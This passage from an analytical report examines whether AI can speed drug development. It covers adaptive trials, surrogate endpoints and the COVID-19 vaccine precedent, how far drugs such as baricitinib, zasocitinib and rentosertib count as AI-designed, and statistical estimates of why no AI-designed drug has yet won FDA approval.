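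The calculation assumes that the drug works from the first day, but many drugs for slowly progressing diseases don't. It also leaves out harm that appears only after years of use. Denosumab, an osteoporosis drug approved in 2010, reduced new spine fractures by 68% in its main trial, as strong an effect as Amodei's argument requires. The trial still followed 7,868 women for three years, partly because hip fractures are much rarer than spine fractures and because patients take the drug for years.

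An effective treatment also makes the next drug harder to test. Doctors usually can't ethically give patients a placebo once a treatment exists, so the new drug has to work better than the existing one, and the difference between two good drugs tends to be small.

Adaptive trials are another way to use fewer patients. The researchers set rules in advance for changing the trial as results arrive, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working or moving more patients to the better treatment. A platform trial goes further by testing several drugs against one shared comparison group and adding new drugs as old ones drop out. These designs mainly reduce recruitment and paperwork, because a company joining a platform doesn't have to sign up hospitals and draw up contracts from scratch. The FDA revised its draft guidance on these designs in June 2026.

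Britain's RECOVERY trial for COVID-19 is the best-known success. It began in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. But its main measure was survival at 28 days. An Alzheimer's trial with the same design would start testing drugs sooner, but would still take as long as any other trial to show whether memory declined more slowly.

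Simulated control groups are the suggestion that depends most directly on AI. A model trained on past patients predicts how each volunteer would have done without the drug. In the cautious version, the trial keeps a real placebo group and uses the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022 for certain trials. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the actual results, the trial needs 25% fewer people. Recruitment takes about 16 months, so this might save about four months.

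The bolder version drops the placebo group entirely, which would save more time but give up the random comparison that Ricks called the slowest part of the process. If care has improved since the model's data were collected, today's patients will do better than the model predicts, and a useless drug will appear to work. The method makes most sense for rare, deadly diseases, where there are few patients and the usual outcome is well known.

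The FDA's move from two confirming trials to one also reduces the number of patients needed and the cost of testing. Eglovitch (2026), *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, reports that the agency published draft guidance in June on when one trial plus supporting evidence is enough. The change probably saves less time than it appears to, because companies often run the two trials at the same time.

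### Getting an answer sooner

Only surrogate endpoints clearly shorten the time a trial must wait for a drug's biological effects. If a blood test after six months reliably predicts heart attacks over five years, a company can use the test results to apply for approval four and a half years sooner.

The FDA already accepts many surrogate endpoints. In July 2026 it approved Lipfendra, a pill, for lowering LDL cholesterol, and Trutakna for reducing the protein that patients with a certain kidney disease lose in their urine. In February it approved the lung cancer drug Hernexeos for previously untreated patients, 44 days after the company applied. According to the FDA (2026), tumours shrank substantially in 76% of these patients, compared with the 30–45% expected from standard treatment. That case combined a strong effect, a surrogate endpoint and a fast review, which is close to what Amodei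 has in mind, although the FDA based its decision on tumour shrinkage, which falls short of a cure.

Surrogate endpoints also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA had used them for about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only around half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Shorter trials could therefore lead to more drugs as well as earlier ones. They could also draw money towards diseases where a drug's effect can be measured quickly, and away from slower ones such as Alzheimer's.

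The difficulty is knowing which measurements to trust. LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate because decades of trials have shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks, whereas raising HDL with Pfizer's torcetrapib did not prevent them.

Getting regulators to accept a surrogate can take years more, even when the data exist. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. She argues that the science was mostly ready, but different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every competitor, and the FDA's process was long and unclear. AI could help analyse the data once companies agreed to share them.

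Regulators could also accept a prediction in place of an experiment, a possibility Narasimhan raised in November. The FDA has taken small steps in this direction. Draft guidance from June 2026 describes how companies can use computer models of the body to choose a safe first dose for people, a choice that has traditionally relied on animal tests. The agency is also encouraging alternatives to animal testing more generally, including AI models and human tissue grown on chips. These could shorten the wait for biological results before human trials begin, but companies would still have to run the trial that shows whether patients get better.

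### The COVID-19 vaccines as a precedent

Optimists often point to the COVID-19 vaccines as proof that drug development can go much faster. FDA leaders had the vaccines in mind when they designed the voucher scheme, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA National Priority Voucher Guide*. The vaccines are also the closest real example of discovery taking no time. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December, 11 months after the design was settled. Full approval came in January 2022.

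Those 11 months show how much idle time a determined government can remove. Companies started each phase before the previous one had finished, and the US government paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna recruited about 30,000 people in three months. Regulators reviewed data as it came in, much as the FDA now plans to do in its real-time trials.

Results also came unusually quickly, because infections were so common and people needed only two doses a few weeks apart. The FDA still wanted at least half the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose, because most serious vaccine reactions appear within that time. Nobody could shorten that wait, and the equivalent wait for a disease that takes ten years to develop would be far longer.

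Discovery took two days only because researchers had already spent years learning from related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, and decades working on mRNA. They have lacked that kind of knowledge for HIV. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, with generous funding and several large human trials, but no regulator has approved one.

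## What counts as an AI-designed drug

The executives' remaining objection was AI's thin record. The evidence people cite most often is that the FDA has never approved an AI-designed drug. That was still true on 6 December 2026 in the most common sense of the phrase, but people use "AI-designed" and similar labels for several things, and in one sense the FDA approved an AI drug in 2022.

### Four ways AI can contribute

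AI can contribute to a drug in at least four ways:

- It can choose the target, by picking out a protein that researchers had not tried to block in that disease.
- It can design the molecule, either by generating a new one or by substantially improving one that chemists already had.
- It can find a new use for an existing drug, which makes the result a repurposed drug.
- It can help somewhere along the way, for example by sorting laboratory results or drafting the application to the FDA.

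"AI-designed" fits best when AI generated or substantially optimised the molecule. "AI-discovered" is looser and also covers drugs for which AI supplied only the target or the idea of using them for a disease. Journalists and companies often use the two terms interchangeably. "Fully AI-designed" is the strictest label and usually means that both the target and the molecule came from AI. Taken literally, it would also exclude any drug that human chemists worked on, so no drug in human trials would qualify.

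The word "AI" also causes confusion. Woody Sherman, chief innovation officer of the drug company PsiThera, complains that people talk about "AI in drug discovery" as if it were one thing. In *Beyond Language* (2026), he accepts that language-based AI helps teams organise information and come up with ideas faster, but thinks a lot is still missing.

No official body settles these questions. The FDA sorts new drugs by criteria such as whether the active ingredient is new and whether the disease is rare, but it has no category for drugs that AI designed. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development excluded the discovery stage. The agency publishes a list of medical devices that use AI, but the software in those devices runs while a doctor uses them on a patient, whereas AI has usually finished its work on a drug molecule before anyone takes the drug. Patents don't help either,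 because US law allows only people to be named as inventors.

An analysis from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argues that the FDA should ask for more evidence when more uncertainty remains about a drug. It contrasts near copies of existing biological medicines, where another trial in patients may add little, with an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target never tested in people. On that view, how well scientists understand the target should matter much more to the agency than which software proposed the molecule.

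### Baricitinib

Baricitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. It blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals inside cells. Chemists at the American company Incyte discovered it without any known help from AI, Eli Lilly licensed it in 2009, and the FDA approved it for arthritis in 2018.

In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, looked for an existing drug that might work against the new coronavirus. They searched a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "this drug blocks this protein" and "this protein helps viruses enter cells". Machine learning had extracted many of the links from published papers. The search pointed to AAK1 because this enzyme helps cells take in outside material, and viruses can use the same route to get in.

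The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of those, 47 were approved medicines, and six blocked the enzyme strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with harsh side effects. The researchers preferred baricitinib, which they thought might both keep the virus out of cells and calm the inflammation it causes. They published the idea in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, a week before the disease was named COVID-19.

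A US government trial then gave 1,033 hospital patients the antiviral remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo. Patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight, and the FDA authorised emergency use of the combination in November 2020. Lilly's own trial of 1,525 patients missed its main goal of stopping patients getting worse, but 8% of those on the drug died within 28 days, against 13% on placebo. Britain's RECOVERY trial, with more than 8,000 patients, found a smaller benefit: 12% of patients given baricitinib died, against 14% of those not given it. Japan approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in April 2021, and the FDA gave full approval in May 2022 for adults in hospital who needed oxygen or help with breathing.

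If finding a new use for an existing drug counts as discovery, baricitinib has a good claim to be the first AI-discovered drug with FDA approval. The FDA approved the new use 27 months after BenevolentAI published the idea. Baricitinib isn't an AI-designed drug, because the molecule was already years old. Anyone who says that no AI-*discovered* drug is on the market therefore has to exclude repurposed drugs, and few people who make the claim mention this.

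There are also reasons to doubt how much the AI contributed. Doctors were already trying drugs that calm inflammation, so someone might well have tested baricitinib anyway. In a Brazilian trial of 289 patients, 18% of those given tofacitinib, a related arthritis drug, died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% of those given a placebo. Tofacitinib hardly affects AAK1, so baricitinib's benefit probably came mostly from its effect on inflammation, which doctors knew about from arthritis. BenevolentAI picked the right drug and predicted that it would reduce inflammation, but the link to AAK1, the most original finding of its search, may have been the least important.

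### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, is the drug closest to making the usual statement false. Plaque psoriasis is an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme from the same family as baricitinib's targets. AI didn't choose this target. Geneticists had already found that people with certain variants of the TYK2 gene are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 blocker, Sotyktu, since 2022.

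The molecule came from Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company that worked with the software maker Schrödinger. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and identified this one in 2020. Takeda, the Japanese drugmaker, bought the programme in 2023 for $4 billion up front. Schrödinger received $111 million from the sale, according to Hunterbrook's *Schrödinger*.

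Whether zasocitinib is AI-designed depends on what one makes of the simulation. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drugmakers, traces the drug to a method called free energy perturbation, which Nimbus and Schrödinger began using on TYK2 around 2016. The method compares two similar molecules, A and B. The software simulates turning A gradually into B, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water, and calculates the energy each change takes:

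difference in binding = energy of the change in the pocket − energy of the change in water

If the result is negative, B attaches more tightly than A. At room temperature, a result of about −1.4 kilocalories per mole means B attaches ten times as tightly. Chemists can therefore compare molecules on a computer before making any of them.

The simulation applies equations for the forces between atoms, whereas a generative model learns from examples which molecules make good drugs. Teams usually add machine learning because the simulations are slow. A team simulates a sample of the molecules, trains a model on the results, uses it to rank thousands of others, and then simulates the most promising ones. This takes much less computing than simulating every molecule, but the model's training data still come from the physics simulations.

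People close to zasocitinib disagree about calling it AI-designed. Graham Heap of Takeda credited "AI design features" for how strongly the drug binds to its target, in an interview with Dermatology Times. News agencies have used similar language, as in Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025). But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, said that the first approved AI drug is "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nimbus's account of its methods, *Evolving Drug Discovery* (LifeSciVC, 2026), lists physics-based design and machine learning as separate technologies that the company adopted over the years, and describes its strategy as using other people's tools well.

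Tummino's caution seems right. If physics-based simulation counts as AI, zasocitinib wouldn't be the first AI drug. Schrödinger also worked with Agios on enasidenib and ivosidenib, two leukaemia drugs that the FDA approved in 2017 and 2018, and hardly anyone calls those AI drugs. Even earlier, chemists used computers to help fit the glaucoma drug dorzolamide to its target, and the FDA approved it in 1994. Zasocitinib is the first AI drug only if the definition requires more machine learning than those older drugs involved, but doesn't require AI to have done most of the design.

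The drug has done well in trials. In two Phase 3 trials across several countries, Takeda randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or Amgen's psoriasis pill Otezla, according to Dermatology Times. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. The first reports gave the figure as "more than half" because they used a stricter measure, a 90% fall in a score that combines how much skin is affected and how severely. About 30% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Wins in Plaque Psoriasis* (2025).

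Serious medical problems were uncommon but more frequent on zasocitinib (3%) than on Otezla (1.5%) or placebo (under 1%), according to AJMC (2026). Takeda said it had seen no new safety concerns.

In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu on every main and secondary goal of a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA accepted the application in September under priority review, its faster track for drugs that may be a significant improvement. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the decision should come in mid-March 2027.

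The comparison of zasocitinib with Sotyktu is better evidence about drug design than the placebo trials, because both drugs act on the same enzyme. It suggests that computer methods helped chemists find a better molecule for a target researchers already accepted. It can't show that AI is good at choosing targets, and most drugs for common diseases fail because the target was wrong. Zasocitinib also treats psoriasis without curing it, and psoriasis is an easy disease to test drugs in because doctors can see the result on the skin within four months.

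### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has a much stronger claim to being called AI-designed, though it is years further from approval. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage but can't halt or reverse it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a notice from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, whose doctors led rentosertib's main trial.

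Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The company trained its target-finding software, PandaOmics, on biological data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs*, a review, the researchers also trained the software on data up to a set date and had it predict targets of interest. They then applied filters, for instance to keep proteins that were new enough to patent and that a small molecule could block. TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, came from the resulting short list.

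Insilico's generative software then proposed molecules that could bond to one spot on the enzyme TNIK, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a survey of drugs for the disease. A water-repelling part of the molecule fills a deep pocket nearby. Ren and colleagues (2024) reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, and that 78 healthy volunteers tolerated the drug in a Phase 1 trial.

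The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 hospitals in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo and the others took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

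Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL, so the gain, if real, is large enough to matter.

The trial had so few patients that chance could still explain the result. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining them gives a difference of about 119 mL, with a plausible range of roughly −10 to 250 mL, which just includes zero.

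Dropouts make the trial's results harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo, according to *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025). Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, four of them while also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average would look better than it should. The researchers said the trial was limited by its small groups, its short follow-up and its inclusion of only patients living in China, but called the results encouraging enough for further study.

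That further study, a Phase 3 trial, began in September 2026, when the first patient received a dose. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Its main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year, and it will also record how long patients go before their disease gets worse. This is a much better test than the previous 12-week trial, because the disease progresses over years and a short-term gain might not last.

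According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts, but even the later date, autumn 2030, would leave only a year for analysis and review. Approval would presumably come from China's regulator first. A separate trial for American patients is only at Phase 2a, so FDA approval before the 2030s looks unlikely.

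If approved, rentosertib would be the first AI drug under almost any definition that involves new molecules, including the usual sense of "fully AI-designed". A more literal reading of that phrase excludes it, because researchers chose the filters that produced the short list, and chemists made and tested the molecules.

There is some dispute about how new the target was. One of the trial's lead investigators says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. But in 2014 researchers in South Korea reported that blocking TNIK in lung cancer cells stopped a change in the cells that also contributes to scarring. The AI may have put together scattered, published clues that people had overlooked. That would still be useful, and OpenAI hopes AI will do this across specialised fields, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a target without such clues.

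Some of the "firsts" claimed for rentosertib are easier to dispute. The Beijing hospital calls it the world's first AI-discovered drug, which ignores baricitinib. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its new trial as the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". Eight months earlier, Generate Biomedicines had dosed the first patient in its own Phase 3 programme for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that the company says it optimised with AI. Insilico's claim holds only if optimising an antibody with AI doesn't count as "generative AI-driven". Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that other closely watched candidates have dropped out much earlier in development, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics.

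### Is the statement still true?

No FDA approval up to 6 December 2026 overturns the statement about AI-designed drugs. Looser versions of it are false.

| Statement: the FDA has approved no drug… | True on 6 December 2026? | Drug that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| whose target and molecule both came from AI | Yes | Rentosertib, probably not before the 2030s |
| whose molecule AI generated or substantially optimised | Yes, unless physics-based simulation counts as AI | Zasocitinib, in March 2027, if its mix of physics and machine learning counts |
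| for a use that AI proposed | No | Baricitinib, approved for COVID-19 in May 2022 |
| that AI helped with at any stage | No | Several, including Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine |

Examples for the last row are easy to find. Pfizer has said that a machine-learning tool helped it check the data from its COVID-19 vaccine trial within a day of the trial reaching the required number of infections, and the FDA approved the vaccine in 2021. By that standard, AI drugs are already common, and the label is almost uninformative.

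Most versions of the statement mention only the FDA. The broader claim that no regulator anywhere has approved an AI drug became harder to defend in September 2026, when Chinese media reported the approval of a new COVID-19 pill as the country's first AI-assisted innovative medicine. The pill, which Diario del Pueblo's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) calls Mprosevir, treats mild to moderate infections in adults. The approval is conditional, which generally means the company can sell the drug while it collects further evidence.

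Scientists at Westlake University in Hangzhou began the project in March 2020. They chose a well-known target, an enzyme the coronavirus needs to copy itself, which Pfizer's Paxlovid also blocks. Then they searched a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each labeled with a strand of DNA. Researchers add the target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick to it, and read the labels of what is left. But many compounds stick in the wrong place or stick to almost anything, and making and testing each candidate separately is slow.

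The search produced more than 100 promising compounds, and the team used an AI model to pick nine of them to make and test. Six of the nine strongly blocked the enzyme. The team took only six months to go from making the enzyme to settling on one compound, WLU6937, according to 金羊网's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026).

Six out of nine is impressive, but the team didn't report how many of the other compounds would have worked, so it's unclear how much the model improved on chance. If half of them would have worked, nine picked at random would have included four or five good ones.

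AI clearly helped with mprosevir, but it is much harder to call the drug AI-designed. The molecule was already in the library, so AI didn't generate it. The team then spent two years trying to improve the compound, WLU6937, with AI models that learned from each round of experiments, but found that the original was the best, so AI didn't substantially optimise it either. The discovery owes more to the DNA-encoded library than to AI, and the Westlake team presents the pill as the world's first approved small-molecule drug discovered that way.

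Huang Jing, who developed the team's models, told a reporter that AI had made the search for new drugs cheaper and more efficient but had not yet changed drug development as a whole, according to 科学网's *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026). He said companies still tend to use it for a single early step, such as improving a known compound against a known target.

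## What the lack of an approved AI-designed drug shows

Companies have used AI to look for new drugs for more than a decade. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies since 2020, according to Primack and Rychlewski. But the FDA has not yet approved a molecule that AI designed, and critics conclude that the promises were inflated. One unnamed chief executive said AI had "let us all down in the last decade", The Next Web reports.

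Defenders answer that the first AI-designed molecules entered human trials too recently to have finished them. CAS, which catalogues chemical research, lists the first three as DSP-1181, EXS21546 and DSP-0038, all designed with software from the British company Exscientia. The earliest, DSP-1181, began its first human trial in January 2020. A drug that entered trials then and took seven years, at the fast end of the usual range, would be approved in early 2027.

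The defence is awkward for anyone who also claims that AI makes drug development fast. A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which Primack and Rychlewski describe, points out that many supporters of AI had promised much shorter timelines. Those supporters can reasonably say that AI has so far shortened only the discovery stage, but that gives little support to a forecast of cures within ten years.

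### How many approvals to expect

Whether the absence is surprising depends on how many AI-discovered candidates have had enough time, and on how many of those would normally succeed. If each has the same chance *p* of approval and there are *n* of them, the chance of seeing no approvals at all is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The best available count comes from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that the study found 75 AI-discovered candidates had entered human trials from 2015 to the end of 2023, and that the number was growing by more than 60% a year.

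The totals below are estimates that assume steady growth of 60% a year, ending at 75. Growth was faster than that, so the true early numbers were probably a little lower. The last three columns apply the success rates from the start of the report, 6.7% and 12.5%, and a round 10%.

| Entered trials by the end of | Estimated candidates | Years available by the end of 2026 | Chance of no approval at 6.7% | At 10% | At 12.5% |
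|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 10 | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| 2017 | 3 | 9 | 81% | 73% | 67% |
| 2018 | 6 | 8 | 66% | 53% | 45% |
| 2019 | 10 | 7 | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| 2020 | 17 | 6 | 31% | 17% | 10% |
| 2021 | 29 | 5 | 13% | 5% | 2% |

The 2019 row is the fairest starting point because it allows seven years for trials and review. If each of the ten candidates had a 10% chance of approval, the average result would be one approval, with a 35% chance of none. If trials and review take ten years, only about two candidates have had time to finish, and an approval would have been surprising.

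The total was about 46 candidates in 2022 and about 75 in 2023. Most of the 75 entered trials in those two years, and hardly any drug gets from its first human trial to approval in three or four years. A critic who counted all 75 would therefore expect too many approvals, seven or eight, and put the chance of none too low, at less than one in 2,000.

The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all push in the same direction:

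- Repurposed drugs made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020, so no more than about five of the ten early candidates were new molecules. With five, the chance of none is 59%. Anyone who keeps the repurposed drugs in the count should also count baricitinib, which the FDA approved for COVID-19 in 2022, and then the number of approvals isn't zero.
- About half of the candidates were for cancer. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs get through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. If five of the ten had a 5% chance and five had 10%, the chance of none would be 46%.
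- Jayatunga and colleagues looked only at companies built around AI, so they missed candidates that large drugmakers found with AI themselves. If there were ten of those as well, the chance of none would fall to 12%.
- Some drugs finish faster than average. That brings a few of the candidates from 2020 and 2021 into the count and makes the absence a bit more surprising.

The calculation also treats the candidates as fully independent, but several came from the same few companies and were designed with the same software. Related candidates tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that none would be approved.

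Under the strictest definition of an AI-designed drug, an approval rate cannot yet be calculated. If DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed molecule in human trials, less than seven years have passed since any such molecule entered them.

A rough estimate based on AI's share of drugs in development gives a similar answer. According to IntuitionLabs, citing the 2024 study, 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development were AI-discovered, or about 1%. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so even if the AI-discovered drugs had been in trials as long as the others, they would account for about one approval every two years.

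The lack of an approved drug is therefore what one would expect if AI-discovered drugs did about as well as other drugs, so it can't show that they do worse. It is slightly better evidence against the stronger claims made for AI, though still weak. If AI had doubled the success rate to 20%, there would be an 11% chance of no approvals from ten candidates and a 33% chance of none from five.

The lack of an approved drug is better evidence that AI hasn't yet shortened human trials than that it produces bad drugs. If AI had already cut the time from first trial to approval to five years, all 29 candidates from the 2021 row would have had time to reach approval. At ordinary success rates, the chance that none of them would be approved is about 5%. Repurposed drugs made up some 15% of the AI pipeline in 2023, or roughly ten drugs. Excluding ten leaves 19 candidates and raises the chance to about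 14%.

By the end of 2030, every candidate from the 2024 study will have had seven years to win approval. About 65 of them are new molecules rather than repurposed drugs. At a 10% success rate, those 65 should produce six or seven approvals, and the chance of none would be about 0.1%. At the lower rate of 6.7%, the chance of none would be about 1%. If the FDA still hasn't approved an AI-discovered molecule by then, the critics' argument will be very strong.

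### What happened to the candidates in trials

Counting approvals leaves out drugs that have finished one phase but not the next. Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted those too, found that 24 AI-discovered candidates had completed Phase 1 by December 2023 and 21 had succeeded (88%). They gave the rate as 80–90%, against historical averages of roughly 40% to 65%. Ten had completed Phase 2 and four had succeeded, a 40% rate close to the historical norm of 30–40%.

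The two results are not equally certain. With 24 candidates, the 95% confidence interval for the true Phase 1 success rate is about 69% to 96%. If the ordinary rate is 60%, chance would produce 21 or more successes less than 1% of the time. But the FDA's guide, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, puts the ordinary rate at about 70%, and at that rate chance would produce that result about 4% of the time. AI-discovered candidates probably pass Phase 1 more often, but how much more depends on which ordinary rate is used for comparison.

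The range for Phase 2 is 17% to 69%. Ten trials are too few to rule out that AI halved the ordinary pass rate or that it doubled it.

People disagree about whether the ten trials show an improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared the 40% success rate with a current industry average of 29% and saw an improvement. Most other writers compare it with the older average and see no improvement. If the true rate were 28%, in line with Norstella's figures, ten trials would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

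Later counts have added many candidates but hardly any results:

| Count | Coverage | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, end of 2023 | Companies built around AI | 75 entered trials, 67 still in them |
| News report, December 2025 | 11 AI biotechnology companies | 8 programmes in human trials, 21 expected by the end of 2026 |
| Industry count, early 2026 | Worldwide | 173 programmes, with about 94 in Phase 1, 56 in Phase 2 and 15 in Phase 3 |

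The second row comes from a copy of the report on Patsnap Synapse. The third appears in *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker* and in many other places, usually without a list of the drugs, and the counts for its three phases add up to 165 instead of 173. The figure of 173 is still plausible, because growth of 60% a year from 75 would have brought the total to about 190 by the end of 2025, before subtracting the programmes that companies had dropped.

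None of these later counts includes a new pass rate. Reviews from autumn 2026 still quote the 80–90% and 40% rates, which both come from one study and are based on 24 and ten drugs respectively. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress at rates similar to those of other compounds. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that these compounds have an 8–12% chance of approval, which is the ordinary range. The evidence is consistent with both conclusions, but also with a moderate improvement or decline.

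### Why passing Phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works

A drug that does nothing can pass Phase 1 if it is safe, because the phase mostly tests the molecule rather than the idea that acting on its target will treat the disease. AI should be good at improving molecules, because drugmakers have decades of data on which chemical features make a molecule toxic or make the liver break it down too quickly.

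Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market. Finding more such molecules doesn't automatically produce more drugs. Shaywitz co-wrote the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper, which also modelled where an improvement would help most. It compared equal gains in speed, cost and success, and found that the largest effect came from raising success in human trials, especially around Phase 2. Much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules, because that is where the data are.

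Jayatunga and colleagues were more hopeful. They combined their Phase 1 and Phase 2 rates with the historical Phase 3 rate and suggested that AI could double the industry's productivity. On Norstella's figures, raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 47% to 88% would nearly double overall success, from 6.7% to about 12.5%, even if AI did not improve the pass rate in Phase 2 or any later stage.

But a company's Phase 1 success rate can affect its Phase 2 rate. Many companies drop weak candidates during Phase 1, so if an AI company moves nearly everything forward, some of the failures that others record in Phase 1 will occur in its Phase 2 trials. A start-up with two drugs and investors to satisfy also has more reason to continue than a large company with 50 drugs. The high Phase 1 rate may therefore reflect which companies run the trials as well as whether AI designed the molecules.

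### Familiar targets and selective reporting

AI companies have often chosen targets that other drugmakers had already tested. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises the view of Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes deal with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If five earlier drugs have blocked a protein without harming anyone, a sixth has a good chance of passing Phase 1, whether a chemist or a computer designed it.

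The wider industry also concentrates on a small number of targets. Shaywitz cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, which found that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline. Each of those targets had more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Booth expects AI to make the crowding worse, because the models work best close to what chemists already know.

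Familiar targets should also improve the odds of success in Phase 2, at least where an earlier drug against the same target has already benefited patients. A 40% success rate, which is ordinary for Phase 2, would then be slightly disappointing for a group of drugs with many such targets. Measuring the shortfall would require matching each AI-discovered drug to a conventional one with a similar target, disease and starting date, and ten drugs are far too few for that.

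*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that much of the outcome data in the 2024 study came from the companies' own announcements rather than independent registries. Companies announce successes promptly but may remove failed candidates from their websites without saying so. Five unreported failures in Phase 1 would cut the success rate there from 88% to 72%, which is about the usual rate. Two in Phase 2 would cut that rate from 40% to 33%.

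The loose label also lets people count successful drugs as AI-designed and leave out the others. If zasocitinib is an AI drug because physics-based simulation helped design it, so is SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug from the same software maker, Schrödinger. Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients in its Phase 1 trial died. Neither side mentions the drug often when arguing about AI's record.

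### Failed and abandoned candidates

Recursion, an American company, became known for training computers to analyze microscope images of cells. Its best-known candidate, REC-994, was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Researchers switched off a gene involved in the disease, which changed how cells looked, and then used software to search about 2,100 known compounds for ones that made the cells look normal again. In principle, this approach could let drugmakers treat a disease without first understanding it.

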